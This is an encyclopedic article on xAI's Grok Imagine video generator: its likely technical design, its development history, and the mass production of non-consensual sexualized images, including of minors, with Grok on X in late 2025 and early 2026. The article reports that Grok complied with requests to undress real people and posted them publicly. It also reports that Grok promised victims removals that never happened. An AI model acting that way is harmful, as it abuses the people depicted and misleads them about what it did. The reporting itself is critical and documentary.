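# Grok Imagine 1.0: xAI's February 2026 video generation model

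## What an AI video generator does, and who made this one

Grok Imagine 1.0 is an AI video generator that the American company xAI released on February 2, 2026. It turns a written description or a picture into a clip of up to 10 seconds with speech, sound effects and music, at a resolution of 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels). The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* that the model topped an independent quality ranking at launch and cost less than most of its competitors. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) described the release as "wrapped in a storm of controversy." Only weeks earlier, users of the social network X had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent.

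### From prompt to clip

xAI disclosed nothing about how the model works or how the company built it. The best hint comes from Ethan He, an engineer who led work on Grok Imagine and has since left. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, the engineer declined to discuss xAI's methods but called the process "quite standard" and explained it with examples from Cosmos, an earlier video model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Other developers have been more open. The fullest account is that of HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026), in *LTX-2*, on a model whose code the software company Lightricks has made public, and Google and OpenAI have published shorter outlines of their own systems. These designs have a lot in common. That Grok Imagine shares them is a reasonable guess, but it is a guess.

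A video generator first has to learn which words go with which pictures, but videos on the web rarely come with usable descriptions. Ethan He gives the example of a mountain video whose title is about how happy the uploader feels that day. Developers therefore use another AI model to caption each clip, and captioning models were themselves first trained on human descriptions. For Cosmos, labelers had to describe a video so fully that a blind listener could reconstruct it. Developers train the generator on still images before video because a billion captioned images take far less computation to process than a billion captioned videos, and the model needs that many captions to learn enough language.

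Suppose a user asks the finished model for a video of a glass sliding off a kitchen table and shattering. A language model converts the sentence into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, which represent its meaning in a form the video network can use. LTX-2 uses Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). It collects the numbers from every layer of Gemma, not just the last, because the early layers hold more about how words sound and the later ones more about what they mean. A model that produces speech needs both kinds of information.

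The network draws the glass in a compressed version of the video, called a latent representation, rather than in pixels. A separate network, the encoder, shrinks real footage to a small grid of numbers, and another, the decoder, turns such a grid back into footage. According to Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report*, learning is more efficient on these compressed versions than on raw pixels or sound waves. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), on the first version of Sora, describes a further step, which cuts the compressed video into "spacetime patches", small blocks of the picture that also span a short stretch of time. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can then process the patches much as it processes words.

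Generation starts from a grid of random noise sized for the finished clip. The transformer estimates what in the grid is noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean latent video remains. The transformer uses the prompt's embeddings in every round. LTX-2 computes each prediction once with the prompt and once without it, then adds a multiple of the difference between them, three times for the picture and seven times for the sound. This moves the result toward the falling glass and away from what the network would have produced without the prompt.

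The sound of the glass breaking has to come at the right moment. One approach is to generate a silent video first and then add a soundtrack. HaCohen and colleagues argue that generating either picture or sound first loses something, because lip movements depend mainly on the speech, while the echo in a room depends on what the room looks like. LTX-2 therefore removes noise from picture and sound at the same time, in two parallel streams that exchange information at every layer and are aligned in time. Google reports that Veo 3 also generates the two jointly. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) advertises "native video-audio generation", which suggests the same approach but doesn't confirm it.

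Finally, the video decoder turns the latent grid into frames. A second decoder turns the latent sound into a spectrogram, a chart of which pitches occur at each moment, and a small network then converts the spectrogram into a sound waveform.

### Diffusion and autoregression

A diffusion model works by removing noise in steps. The main alternative is an autoregressive model, which predicts each piece of its output from the pieces before it, the way a language model generates a sentence.

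To make the clip of the falling glass, a diffusion model usually starts with noise in every frame and sharpens all the frames together, so the glass on the table and the shards on the floor constrain each other. An autoregressive model generates the clip in order, starting with the glass on the table and basing each moment on what came before. If it mistakenly adds a handle to the glass in the tenth frame, later frames tend to keep the handle. But the opening frames can play while the model is still generating the crash, whereas the diffusion model has nothing to show until the whole clip is done.

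Researchers have mostly worked on diffusion models. In *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 321 papers on video generation with diffusion models at the leading computer vision conferences in 2025, against 37 with autoregressive ones. They attribute part of the autoregressive models' lower picture quality to the way these models usually store video, as a sequence of entries from a fixed vocabulary, which discards fine detail that diffusion models keep.

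Some systems combine the two methods, generating frames in order but removing noise within each step. *Accelerating Video Inverse Problem Solvers with Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2026) names Self Forcing as a leading example. During training, that model continues from its own earlier frames rather than from real footage, which exposes it to its own errors before release. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) describes OmniForcing, a system that had applied the same idea to video with sound by autumn 2026. Ethan He's account of the standard process makes it likelier that xAI's video model is a plain diffusion model, but this is not certain, because xAI presented its 2024 image model, Aurora, as autoregressive.

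### Why length, resolution and sound are costly

A 720p frame has 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels. At 24 frames a second, a common rate in film, a ten-second clip has 240 frames and 221,184,000 pixels, each with three color values. (The frame rate is an illustration, not xAI's specification.) Ethan He considers it impossible for a transformer to handle even a single million-pixel image pixel by pixel, and this clip has more than two hundred times as many pixels.

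Compression greatly reduces the number. *Ovi* (2025), a paper on an open model that makes video with sound, describes a compressor in the Wan 2.2 model family that reduces height and width by a factor of 16 each and time by a factor of four. This compressor would reduce the ten-second clip to a latent grid of about 216,000 positions.

A basic transformer compares every position with every other, which here means about 47 billion comparisons in each layer at each step of noise removal. Hu and colleagues point out that the amount of data grows in proportion to a video's length, while this part of the computation often grows with the square of the length. A 20-second clip has twice as many positions and needs four times as many comparisons. Going from 480p (854 by 480 pixels) to 720p multiplies the pixels by about 2.25 and the comparisons by about five. Designers can reduce the number of comparisons,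 for example by comparing positions only within a frame and then only across time. LTX-2 reaches its highest resolution by making a draft of about half a megapixel, enlarging it and refining it in overlapping tiles.

A model's engineering can affect generation time more than the size of the clip does. HaCohen and colleagues timed their own model, LTX-2, against Wan 2.2 on 121 frames of 720p video, about five seconds, using one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds per step, with sound, while Wan 2.2 took 22.3 seconds, without sound. At 40 steps, for example, LTX-2 would take about 49 seconds and Wan 2.2 about 15 minutes. The figures come from LTX-2's developer, but the gap is wide enough to allow for some bias. It also suggests why companies can charge very different prices for clips that look equally good.

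Longer videos have a problem that computing power alone does not solve. After roughly 20 seconds, LTX-2's scenes start to drift and the sound falls out of sync with the picture.

Sound adds little data. LTX-2 stores about 25 audio positions per second, so ten seconds of sound take up 250 positions, compared with 216,000 for the picture in the example above. But the audio stream adds 5 billion parameters to the video stream's 14 billion. The training clips also need informative soundtracks, which rules out much of the available footage. Their captions must transcribe the dialogue and identify the speaker, language and accent. Sound also introduces new errors, such as giving a line to the wrong person, which LTX-2 sometimes does in scenes with several people.

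### What users can ask for, and where

In text-to-video, the model generates the whole clip from a written prompt. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a picture, which the model animates. Hu and colleagues describe one common method, in which the program places the encoded picture at its position in the sequence, fills the other positions with blanks and noise, and marks the frame that was supplied. In video editing, the model changes existing footage according to an instruction. xAI's examples include removing an object, swapping a prop, turning a sunny scene to winter and redrawing a whole clip in another style.

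The distinction also matters because a picture or video that a user supplies may show a real person. Google tested Veo 3 for dangerous capabilities such as self-replication and help with cyberattacks, and found little evidence of risk. The only ability it singled out was the image-to-video model's ability to make "quite good deep-fakes", though they were worse than those made by dedicated tools.

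Most people use Grok Imagine through an app. They type a prompt on grok.com, on X or in the Grok mobile app and get a clip of up to 10 seconds. Developers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model, and xAI bills them for the output. Clips made through the API can be up to 15 seconds long. According to TestingCatalog (2026), the software submits a job, receives an identification number and collects the video when it is ready. xAI opened the API on January 28, 2026, five days before version 1.0 reached the apps, and the model it uses is called grok-imagine-video. Other companies, including the video service HeyGen, have built the model into their own products, so people can also use it without opening Grok.

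### xAI and its rivals

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. That November, the company introduced Grok, a chatbot that also makes images and video. In March 2025, xAI merged with X Corp., the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter), which Musk had bought in 2022. The merged company controlled the model, the chatbot most people used to access it, and a network where they could immediately post the results. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on the day Grok Imagine 1.0 was released. The business became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October.

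In its API announcement, xAI compared Grok Imagine with two families of models, Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, on quality, speed and price in making videos from text.

Google released Veo 3.1 in October 2025 with richer sound. It could also build videos of a minute or more by starting each new clip from the final second of the last (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025, *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*). An update on January 13, 2026, added vertical video and 4K (Fortin, 2026, *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API*). 4K is a far higher resolution than Grok Imagine's 720p.

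OpenAI launched Sora 2, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, two weeks before Veo 3.1. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented the model together with a new social app in which people could put themselves and, with permission, their friends into generated scenes. OpenAI was trying to build a social network around its video model, whereas xAI added its model to one that already had users. OpenAI withdrew both the app and the model during 2026.

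## From the Aurora image model to the first Grok Imagine videos, 2024 to 2025

xAI offered image generation before it had an image model of its own. On August 14, 2024, it announced Grok-2, a new version of its chatbot's language model, and let users ask for pictures as well as text. The pictures came from Flux, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. Only paying subscribers of X could use Grok at the time. xAI opened it to everyone on December 6, with usage limits, and within a day some users noticed that Grok was drawing with something new.

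Users of the new model, Aurora, posted images of Musk and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that looked remarkably close to real photographs, according to The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024). At first it was unclear whether Aurora was a reworked version of Flux, the image model Grok had been using. On December 9, 2024, xAI announced Aurora as its own model, available on X immediately in some countries and to all users within a week. Aurora seemed to have completely replaced Flux in Grok, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok Aurora image generator is live*.

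xAI presented realistic portraits of people as one of Aurora's strengths. A comparison that the company supplied shows Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E refusing to draw Musk, while the other generators complied. The German technology site heise online, in *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok*, judged that Aurora had about as few guardrails as the rest of the chatbot.

### How Aurora makes and edits pictures

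xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora as an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network trained to predict the next token from a mixture of text and images, using "billions of examples from the internet". xAI gave no further detail, such as the network's size or how it turns images into tokens, so the explanation below follows the usual method for models of this type.

A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. To turn pictures into tokens, developers train a separate network called a tokenizer. It cuts the picture into small squares and replaces each one with the closest match from a fixed list of visual patterns. If the squares are 16 pixels wide, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. The tokens, taken row by row, form a sequence that a language model can process like a long text.

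During training, the network sees the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a prompt c and a picture with tokens x₁ to x₄₀₉₆, the probability of the whole picture is a product of 4,096 such predictions:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x₄₀₉₆ | c, x₁, …, x₄₀₉₅)

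To draw a red mug, the network picks a first token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, picks the second, and continues this way to the bottom right corner of the image. Once it has drawn the rim, it has to continue the mug in the rows below. A decoder then turns the tokens back into pixels.

The same network can also edit pictures because it was trained on a mix of text and pictures, which alternate on web pages. It learns to illustrate when a picture follows a description and to describe when text follows a picture. For an edit, the program gives the network the tokens of the user's photo followed by the instruction, and the network predicts a new picture from both. One of xAI's examples turns a photo of a cat into an anime drawing. Because the original is still in the sequence, the network can copy the parts that the instruction doesn't change, but it redraws the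 whole picture and may change details that the user wanted to keep.

A mixture-of-experts network saves computation by having far more parameters than it uses for any one token. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large block of calculations in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Ethan He, the former xAI engineer, told Latent Space that developers were exploring the same design for video, with perhaps 20 billion parameters active out of hundreds of billions.

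Aurora could take pictures as input from the start, but xAI withheld the editing feature in December 2024 and promised it "soon". The feature arrived in March 2025 and let users upload a photo, describe a change in words and get an altered version. That month, xAI also bought a company that made video.

### Hotshot

Hotshot was a small startup founded by Aakash Sastry, its chief executive, and John Mullan. It began in 2023 with a tool for making and editing images and turned to video the following year. Its investors included Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. On March 17, 2025, Sastry announced on X that xAI had acquired the startup. The companies did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025).

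The startup had experience with video models that xAI lacked. According to Maginative, it had built three and trained them on 600 million clips captioned by a neural network. SiliconANGLE reported that its video model could produce videos of up to 10 seconds at 1,280 by 720 pixels. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the same limits in the apps almost eleven months later.

Hotshot closed its service after the sale and gave users until the end of March to download their videos. The team said it was "excited to continue scaling these efforts" on Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI buys AI video generation startup Hotshot*. Grok 3, then a month old, could not make video. Musk replied to the announcement with "Cool AI video coming soon!", according to ETCentric's *With Hotshot Purchase, xAI to Bring Generative Video to Grok* (2025).

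### Grok Imagine 0.1, August 2025

At the end of July 2025, the official Grok account on X announced Imagine, a feature that would make six-second videos with sound, TIME (2025) reported. xAI released it on August 4 and later called this version v0.1.

At first only subscribers could use it. They paid $30 a month for SuperGrok, the chatbot's paid plan, or $35 for Premium+, the top subscription on X, according to TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*. On August 7, three days after the release, xAI made the feature free for all users.

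Version 0.1 was an image-to-video tool with an image generator in front of it, so it could not make a video from words alone. A user typed or spoke a description of a scene and got a set of still images. The video tool then animated one of these or a picture from the user's own gallery, as ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (2025) explained. TechRadar and TIME gave the clip length as about six seconds. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* gave 15 seconds, which is probably a mistake.

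The sound was background music and effects that fitted the scene. TIME, TechRadar and ETCentric reported sound at the time, although some later articles describe the first version as silent.

### The "spicy" mode

The app offered four settings for animating a picture: normal, fun, custom and spicy. Before the release, xAI employee Mati Roy wrote on X that the spicy setting "can do nudity", but later deleted the post. Google and OpenAI, xAI's main competitors, tried to keep all nudity out of their video generators.

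On August 5, the day after the release, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge published *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). On Weatherbed's first attempt, the spicy setting produced a topless video of a recognizable Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Other clips were only suggestive, but in several the singer's likeness took off most of its clothing. The Verge had chosen Swift because sexual deepfakes of her had spread on X in January 2024, and its reporters assumed that xAI would have protected her first.

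xAI did have filters, and The Verge's results indicate where. The image generator returned blank squares when Weatherbed asked for nude pictures of anyone. It would draw realistic children, and the app still offered the spicy setting for those pictures, but in all of the reporter's tests the resulting videos contained only ordinary movement. So xAI had blocked nudity in still images and, as far as one reporter could establish, sexual videos of children. There was no comparable block for famous adults, even though the company's own acceptable use policy prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner".

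Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who had helped draft a British law against such images, said in BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design." The BBC could not independently verify The Verge's videos. It reported that another technology site, Gizmodo, had obtained similar clips of famous women, though some of Gizmodo's attempts ended in a blurred video or a notice that moderation had stopped it. The two tests show that the problem was real, but not how often it occurred. They do not fully support McGlynn's charge of intent in Swift's case, though xAI clearly meant to allow nudity in general, since it had built a setting for it.

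The age check was also weak. The app asked for a year of birth once and required no proof. The Consumer Federation of America wrote in *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) that on phones the app filled in 2000 by default, which makes the user an adult. British law had required effective age checks for pornography since late July, and the regulator Ofcom told the BBC that the law covered generative AI tools that could produce it.

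The federation, an association of consumer groups, sent its letter on August 14 to state and federal prosecutors and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The federation and fourteen other signers argued that xAI was probably breaking state laws against non-consensual intimate imagery, as well as rules on unfair business practices and children's privacy. Some of their points were conjecture, such as the assumption that xAI had trained the model on many photos of real people. This is likely, but xAI had not disclosed its training data.

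When the signers tested the app on August 11, it offered the spicy setting only for pictures that Grok had generated, not for photos that users uploaded. That made it harder to undress a neighbor or a classmate than a celebrity whom the image generator could already draw. The signers warned that lifting this limit would be "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment", and that a flood of deepfakes would follow. From late December 2025, X users did make sexualized images of real people from photos, on a scale that led X to announce new restrictions in mid-January, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

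xAI's public answer in August was thin. The BBC asked the company for comment and had no reply to report. Musk talked about growth instead, announcing that users had made more than 34 million images since the release, and, according to Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, described the product as "optimized for maximum fun". Ethan He gave a milder picture when Latent Space raised the subject of safety in 2026. Grok Imagine put watermarks on its videos in countries that require them, the engineer said, and xAI took many videos down very quickly. Neither measure would have stopped the app from making the clips that The Verge described.

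### Version 0.9, October 2025

Musk announced the next version on October 5, five days after OpenAI launched Sora 2, according to The Hans India's *Grok Imagine 0.9 Launched by Elon Musk*. xAI followed with its announcement on October 7. In a post reproduced by the Korean site Startup Recipe, the company presented v0.9 as a new model and promised "massive upgrades from v0.1", including better pictures, movement and sound. Version 0.9 was free in all xAI products from launch. xAI did not give a resolution or clip length in the post.

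The biggest change was in the sound, as characters could now speak and sing with matching lip movements. Startup Recipe also reported that fast motion no longer broke up the picture and that the model could shift focus within a shot. Users could start from a text prompt or a picture, according to CometAPI, which resells access to AI models.

Speed was the other selling point. Influencer Marketing Hub reported that a standard clip took as little as five seconds and a high-resolution one less than fifteen, but cited no test for these figures. Step distillation, a technique Ethan He described in the interview, makes them plausible. A full diffusion model may need about 100 rounds of noise removal for one clip. Developers then train a second model to produce a similar result in ten rounds or fewer. The second model's task is easier because it only has to match the first model's output, which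 is far less varied than the videos on the whole internet. Some versions of Nvidia's Cosmos needed only four or eight rounds.

Ethan He believes that v0.9 was the first model to generate picture and sound together for a mass audience. Google's Veo 3 had already offered joint generation in May 2025, so the claim depends on what counts as a mass audience. One difficulty, according to the engineer, was that a soundtrack has to match the picture moment by moment, while a caption matches a video only loosely because it rarely states what happens at which second. Another was that most of the AI models that write captions for training videos could not process audio, and even those that understood speech were poor at describing the beat and tone of music. The team therefore needed a lot of human work as well as machine-written captions. It wanted descriptions complete enough for a deaf reader to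 imagine the music.

### Who built it

According to the same interview, Ethan He had spent about a year building Cosmos at Nvidia and concluded that video models, like language models, improve with scale. He joined xAI in mid-2025 for its computing power. Work on v0.9 began with "no infra, no data, and no model," and "a few engineers" finished it in three months.

Ethan He attributes the speed partly to experience, since this was the second time, and partly to how xAI worked. The team met about once a day and spent the rest of its time building. Managers set the deadline by adding up the minimum time needed to collect videos, train the model and get labels from human labelers, taking into account how much more hardware would shorten the training. xAI's existing data and training systems let the engineers try many versions quickly. Most of the gains in quality came from finding small bugs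 in the data and training software, and few came from new algorithms.

The interview also includes cost estimates, which are for a generic project and not from xAI's accounts. A billion videos of five megabytes each fill five petabytes, and the compressed versions that the model trains on take up about as much again. Ethan He put the two together at tens of petabytes. One of the hosts looked up Amazon's prices and found about $100,000 a month to store five petabytes and $230,000 to transfer them out once. Ethan He estimated that repeated training runs would bring the total to a few million dollars a month, not counting chips. The training itself costs about as much as training a medium-sized language model.

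Ethan He calls v0.9 Grok Imagine's first model. xAI released it in October, after three months of work that began in mid-2025. But xAI had already released v0.1 in August, when that work had barely begun, and it is unclear who built v0.1. The Hotshot team, which had joined in March with three finished models, is the obvious candidate, though this is a guess based on the dates. The phrase "no data, and no model" is also hard to reconcile with xAI's purchase of Hotshot, which had trained on 600 million clips. Either xAI started again from nothing, or the phrase describes only the new team's starting point.

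Latent Space billed Ethan He as "Grok Imagine Lead" when it published the interview in June 2026, and the introduction on the podcast's page calls the engineer "the guy who led it". In the interview, however, Ethan He describes v0.9 as the work of a small group and claims to have led only a later team on "world models", which generate long videos that respond to the user in real time. The interview is good first-hand evidence of how the work went, but it doesn't establish who was in charge.

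### Is Grok Imagine 1.0 built on Aurora?

Several companies that sell or write about AI tools state that Grok Imagine runs on Aurora, and readers have concluded that version 1.0 is an autoregressive model. ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Imagine* says most plainly that "Grok Imagine is powered by Aurora", but that page describes a still-image generator released in December 2024. It applies the product's current name to the old image model and has no bearing on video. CometAPI placed v0.9 in a "Grok / Aurora family" without explanation. Influencer Marketing Hub credited v0.9 to a "new Aurora engine" that synchronizes sound, but nothing in xAI's description of Aurora resembles this.

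ETCentric reported the opposite in August 2025, saying that xAI had retired Aurora in May after a series of offensive posts and that Imagine was its replacement. These accounts contradict each other, and none is based on a published design for version 1.0. DeepLearning.AI noted in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* that xAI had not released one.

xAI has documented little. Aurora is an autoregressive model that makes still images, and its December 2024 announcement does not mention video. xAI later added a notice to the announcement that reads "A newer model is available" and directs readers to the Grok Imagine API. The company therefore treats the two as different models, though the notice does not rule out that the newer one was developed from Aurora.

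Grok Imagine may descend from Aurora, since developers normally train an image model first and extend it to video, and Aurora was the image model xAI had. But Ethan He recalled starting with no model, and the interview contains another hint against the connection. When the hosts remarked on how fast Grok's image generation was, he mentioned distillation among the reasons, referring back to the method for reducing the number of noise-removal rounds. That method applies to diffusion models, because a model that generates an image token by token has no such rounds.

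Some recent image generators combine the two approaches, with a language model that plans the picture and a diffusion component, or "head", that draws it. One of the hosts also inferred from the conversation that Grok's image model did not work this way. Ethan He replied, "I cannot comment on that." The evidence favors a diffusion model that xAI built separately from Aurora, but it all comes from one former employee who was careful not to confirm it.

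The word "autoregressive" could still be accurate in a looser sense. Ethan He later worked on a feature that extends a finished video. It generates each new clip with the earlier ones as context so that voices and objects stay the same. Such a system is autoregressive from clip to clip, even if it makes each clip by removing noise.

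## Sexualized images made with Grok in the weeks before the release

On December 25, 2025, Musk invited X users to try a new way to edit pictures and videos with Grok. X had added a button that appeared when a user pointed at a picture. It opened a text box for describing a change, and Grok returned the altered picture in seconds. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), X did not notify the person who posted the original and offered no way to opt out. Artists were among the first to protest, and some said they would stop posting their work. Within a week, the main victims were women who posted photos of themselves.

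Besides using the button, users could mention Grok's X account under someone else's photo and get an altered version as a public reply. They could also use the chatbot directly through a Grok tab in X. Outside X, the Grok app and grok.com offered Grok Imagine, which made pictures and videos and kept them private unless the user shared them. Nearly all the figures from these weeks are for the public replies, because outsiders could collect those.

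### The public replies

X users had been asking the Grok account to undress women since at least May 2025. In December, Copyleaks, which detects plagiarism and AI-made content, estimated that Grok was making about one non-consensual sexualized image a minute, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026).

In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge in images to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. From December 31 to January 8 it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Musk's post probably contributed, but the trend had been growing all month and the edit button was only a week old, so the timing alone doesn't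 show how much.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself with her cat shortly before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok to undress her and assumed it would not comply. Soon images of her nearly naked were circulating on X, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). When Yukari protested, copycats asked for more explicit ones.

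Complaining to X did not reliably help either. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported two altered photos of her and never got a reply. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X found no violation of its rules. A costume performer said that blocking the Grok account and publicly refusing consent had made no difference, and that she couldn't leave X because her work depended on it. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg article, describes both cases.

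Most users who mentioned Grok were replying to someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those were to another user's post. These figures include people who only asked Grok a question. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for images.

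### How many images there were

In the first count, on January 2, Reuters reviewed the public requests to Grok over ten minutes at midday US Eastern Time and found 102 attempts to have it put people in photographs into bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, together over a quarter of the attempts. Ten minutes is too short a period to estimate a daily rate from, and Reuters could not determine the full scale of such requests. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so later data collections may have missed some of the activity.

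Bouchaud's study covered a longer period, from December 25 to January 1. Bouchaud used Gemini, a Google AI model, to describe 20,000 images that the account had posted in that time for some 8,500 users. In 53% of the images, someone was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of the people shown this way appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. The sample did not include every image the account posted, and minimal attire does not prove that an image was made without consent.

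The study's figure for minors, which news articles often quoted, is easy to misread because it includes people in any clothing. Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud then reviewed these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of the children in the full set of 2% looked younger than five.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, followed Grok's account on X for 24 hours from January 5 to 6. Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour and calculated that they made up 85% of Grok's output. Five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour, but The Star does not make clear whether that was the average for each site or the total for all five. X produced about 17 times as many as the five sites together if it was the average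 for each, and about 85 times as many if it was the total.

Two larger estimates appeared on January 22. For the first, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that sexualized images of women made up at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days.

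The second came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 29 and January 8 and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the calculation, which applies this share to a total of 4.6 million images to get about three million sexualized ones. The group counted images of men and children as well as women, and its definition included swimwear. Musk had sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January.

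The center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated from them that there were more than 23,000 in total. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds an error that is harder to quantify.

These numbers should not be added together, because the periods overlap and the same picture could be in Oh's count, the Times estimate and the center's estimate. The 1.8 million and three million figures measure slightly different things but cover mostly the same images. Reuters counted requests, while the others counted pictures. None of the large studies established whether each picture showed a real person or whether that person had agreed, so no total is strictly a count of non-consensual images.

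The estimates partly agree. Bouchaud's percentages imply that about 43% of the images in the last week of December showed women in minimal attire, close to the 41% that the Times found for the first week of January using other software. Oh's figures are further from the Times's. If 6,700 images were 85% of an hour's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 an hour, but the Times total works out at more than 20,000 an hour. Either Oh's collection missed many posts or January 5 was a quiet day. It still seems safe to say that the account posted well over a million sexualized images in nine days, since the lower of the two large estimates was conservative and counted only women.

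Conger and colleagues compared this with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison shows how much faster a chatbot with its own social network can spread such material. But pornographic videos differ from pictures of people in bikinis, so the number of files is a poor measure of which did more harm.

### The app and the website

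On January 7, Wired reported, with AI Forensics, that people were using Grok's app and website to make pictures and videos with full nudity and sexual acts, some showing famous women. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, called this output "vastly more explicit" than what the Grok account posted on X.

AI Forensics had recovered about 800 items made with Grok Imagine, nearly a tenth of which appeared to show very young, photorealistic people in sexual acts. It later analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. Neither share can be applied to Grok's output as a whole, because the researchers examined what they could recover and not a random selection. AI Forensics said it was still finding images and videos of suspected minors on January 19, and that it reported them to French regulators and to a French organization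 that handles such material.

On January 8, 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, announced in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making such images with Grok Imagine. The analysts could confirm what the images showed, but the link to Grok rested partly on the users' claims.

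How common any of this was is unknown. Only xAI could see what people made in private, and it published no figures.

### What Musk and X said

On January 2, Musk responded with laughing emojis to edited pictures of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. The next day he said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." X's safety team made its first official statement the same day, saying that X removed illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, permanently suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the police where necessary.

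Both statements held users responsible, which is partly fair because users requested every picture. But Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that neither statement offered a change to Grok. Punishment comes after a picture has been published, and much of what the account posted may not have been illegal everywhere.

DW quoted a statement from the Grok account that child sexual abuse material was "illegal and prohibited", and AI Forensics lists a December 28 post apologizing for a sexualized picture of two girls. The chatbot generates such posts in response to users, so they are not evidence of what xAI knew or had decided. Grok often replied to victims with promises to remove images that then stayed online. xAI's automatic reply to reporters was "Legacy Media Lies."

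X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on January 6 that use of the site had reached a record, but did not mention the images. xAI said the same week that it had raised $20 billion. Gold (2026), in *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation*, cited earlier CNN reporting that Musk had complained about Grok Imagine's guardrails at a meeting in the weeks before the surge. Three senior members of xAI's safety team, including the head of product safety, left in the same period. The timing suggests that someone may have loosened the filters, but doesn't establish it.

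After Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, raised the possibility of banning X, Musk replied on January 10 that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship." On January 14 he wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" made with Grok, "literally zero." The claim covered only nudity that he knew of, whereas most of the 30 images that Bouchaud found on X showed bikinis or transparent clothing. Even so, the Internet Watch Foundation had announced six days earlier that it had found topless images of girls that appeared to come from Grok.

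### The limits of January 9 and January 14

X made its first change overnight between January 8 and 9. When people without a subscription asked the Grok account for a picture, it replied that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. The limit applied only to public replies. Gold reported that anyone could still use the edit button on X, and that the app and website still made pictures and videos for free.

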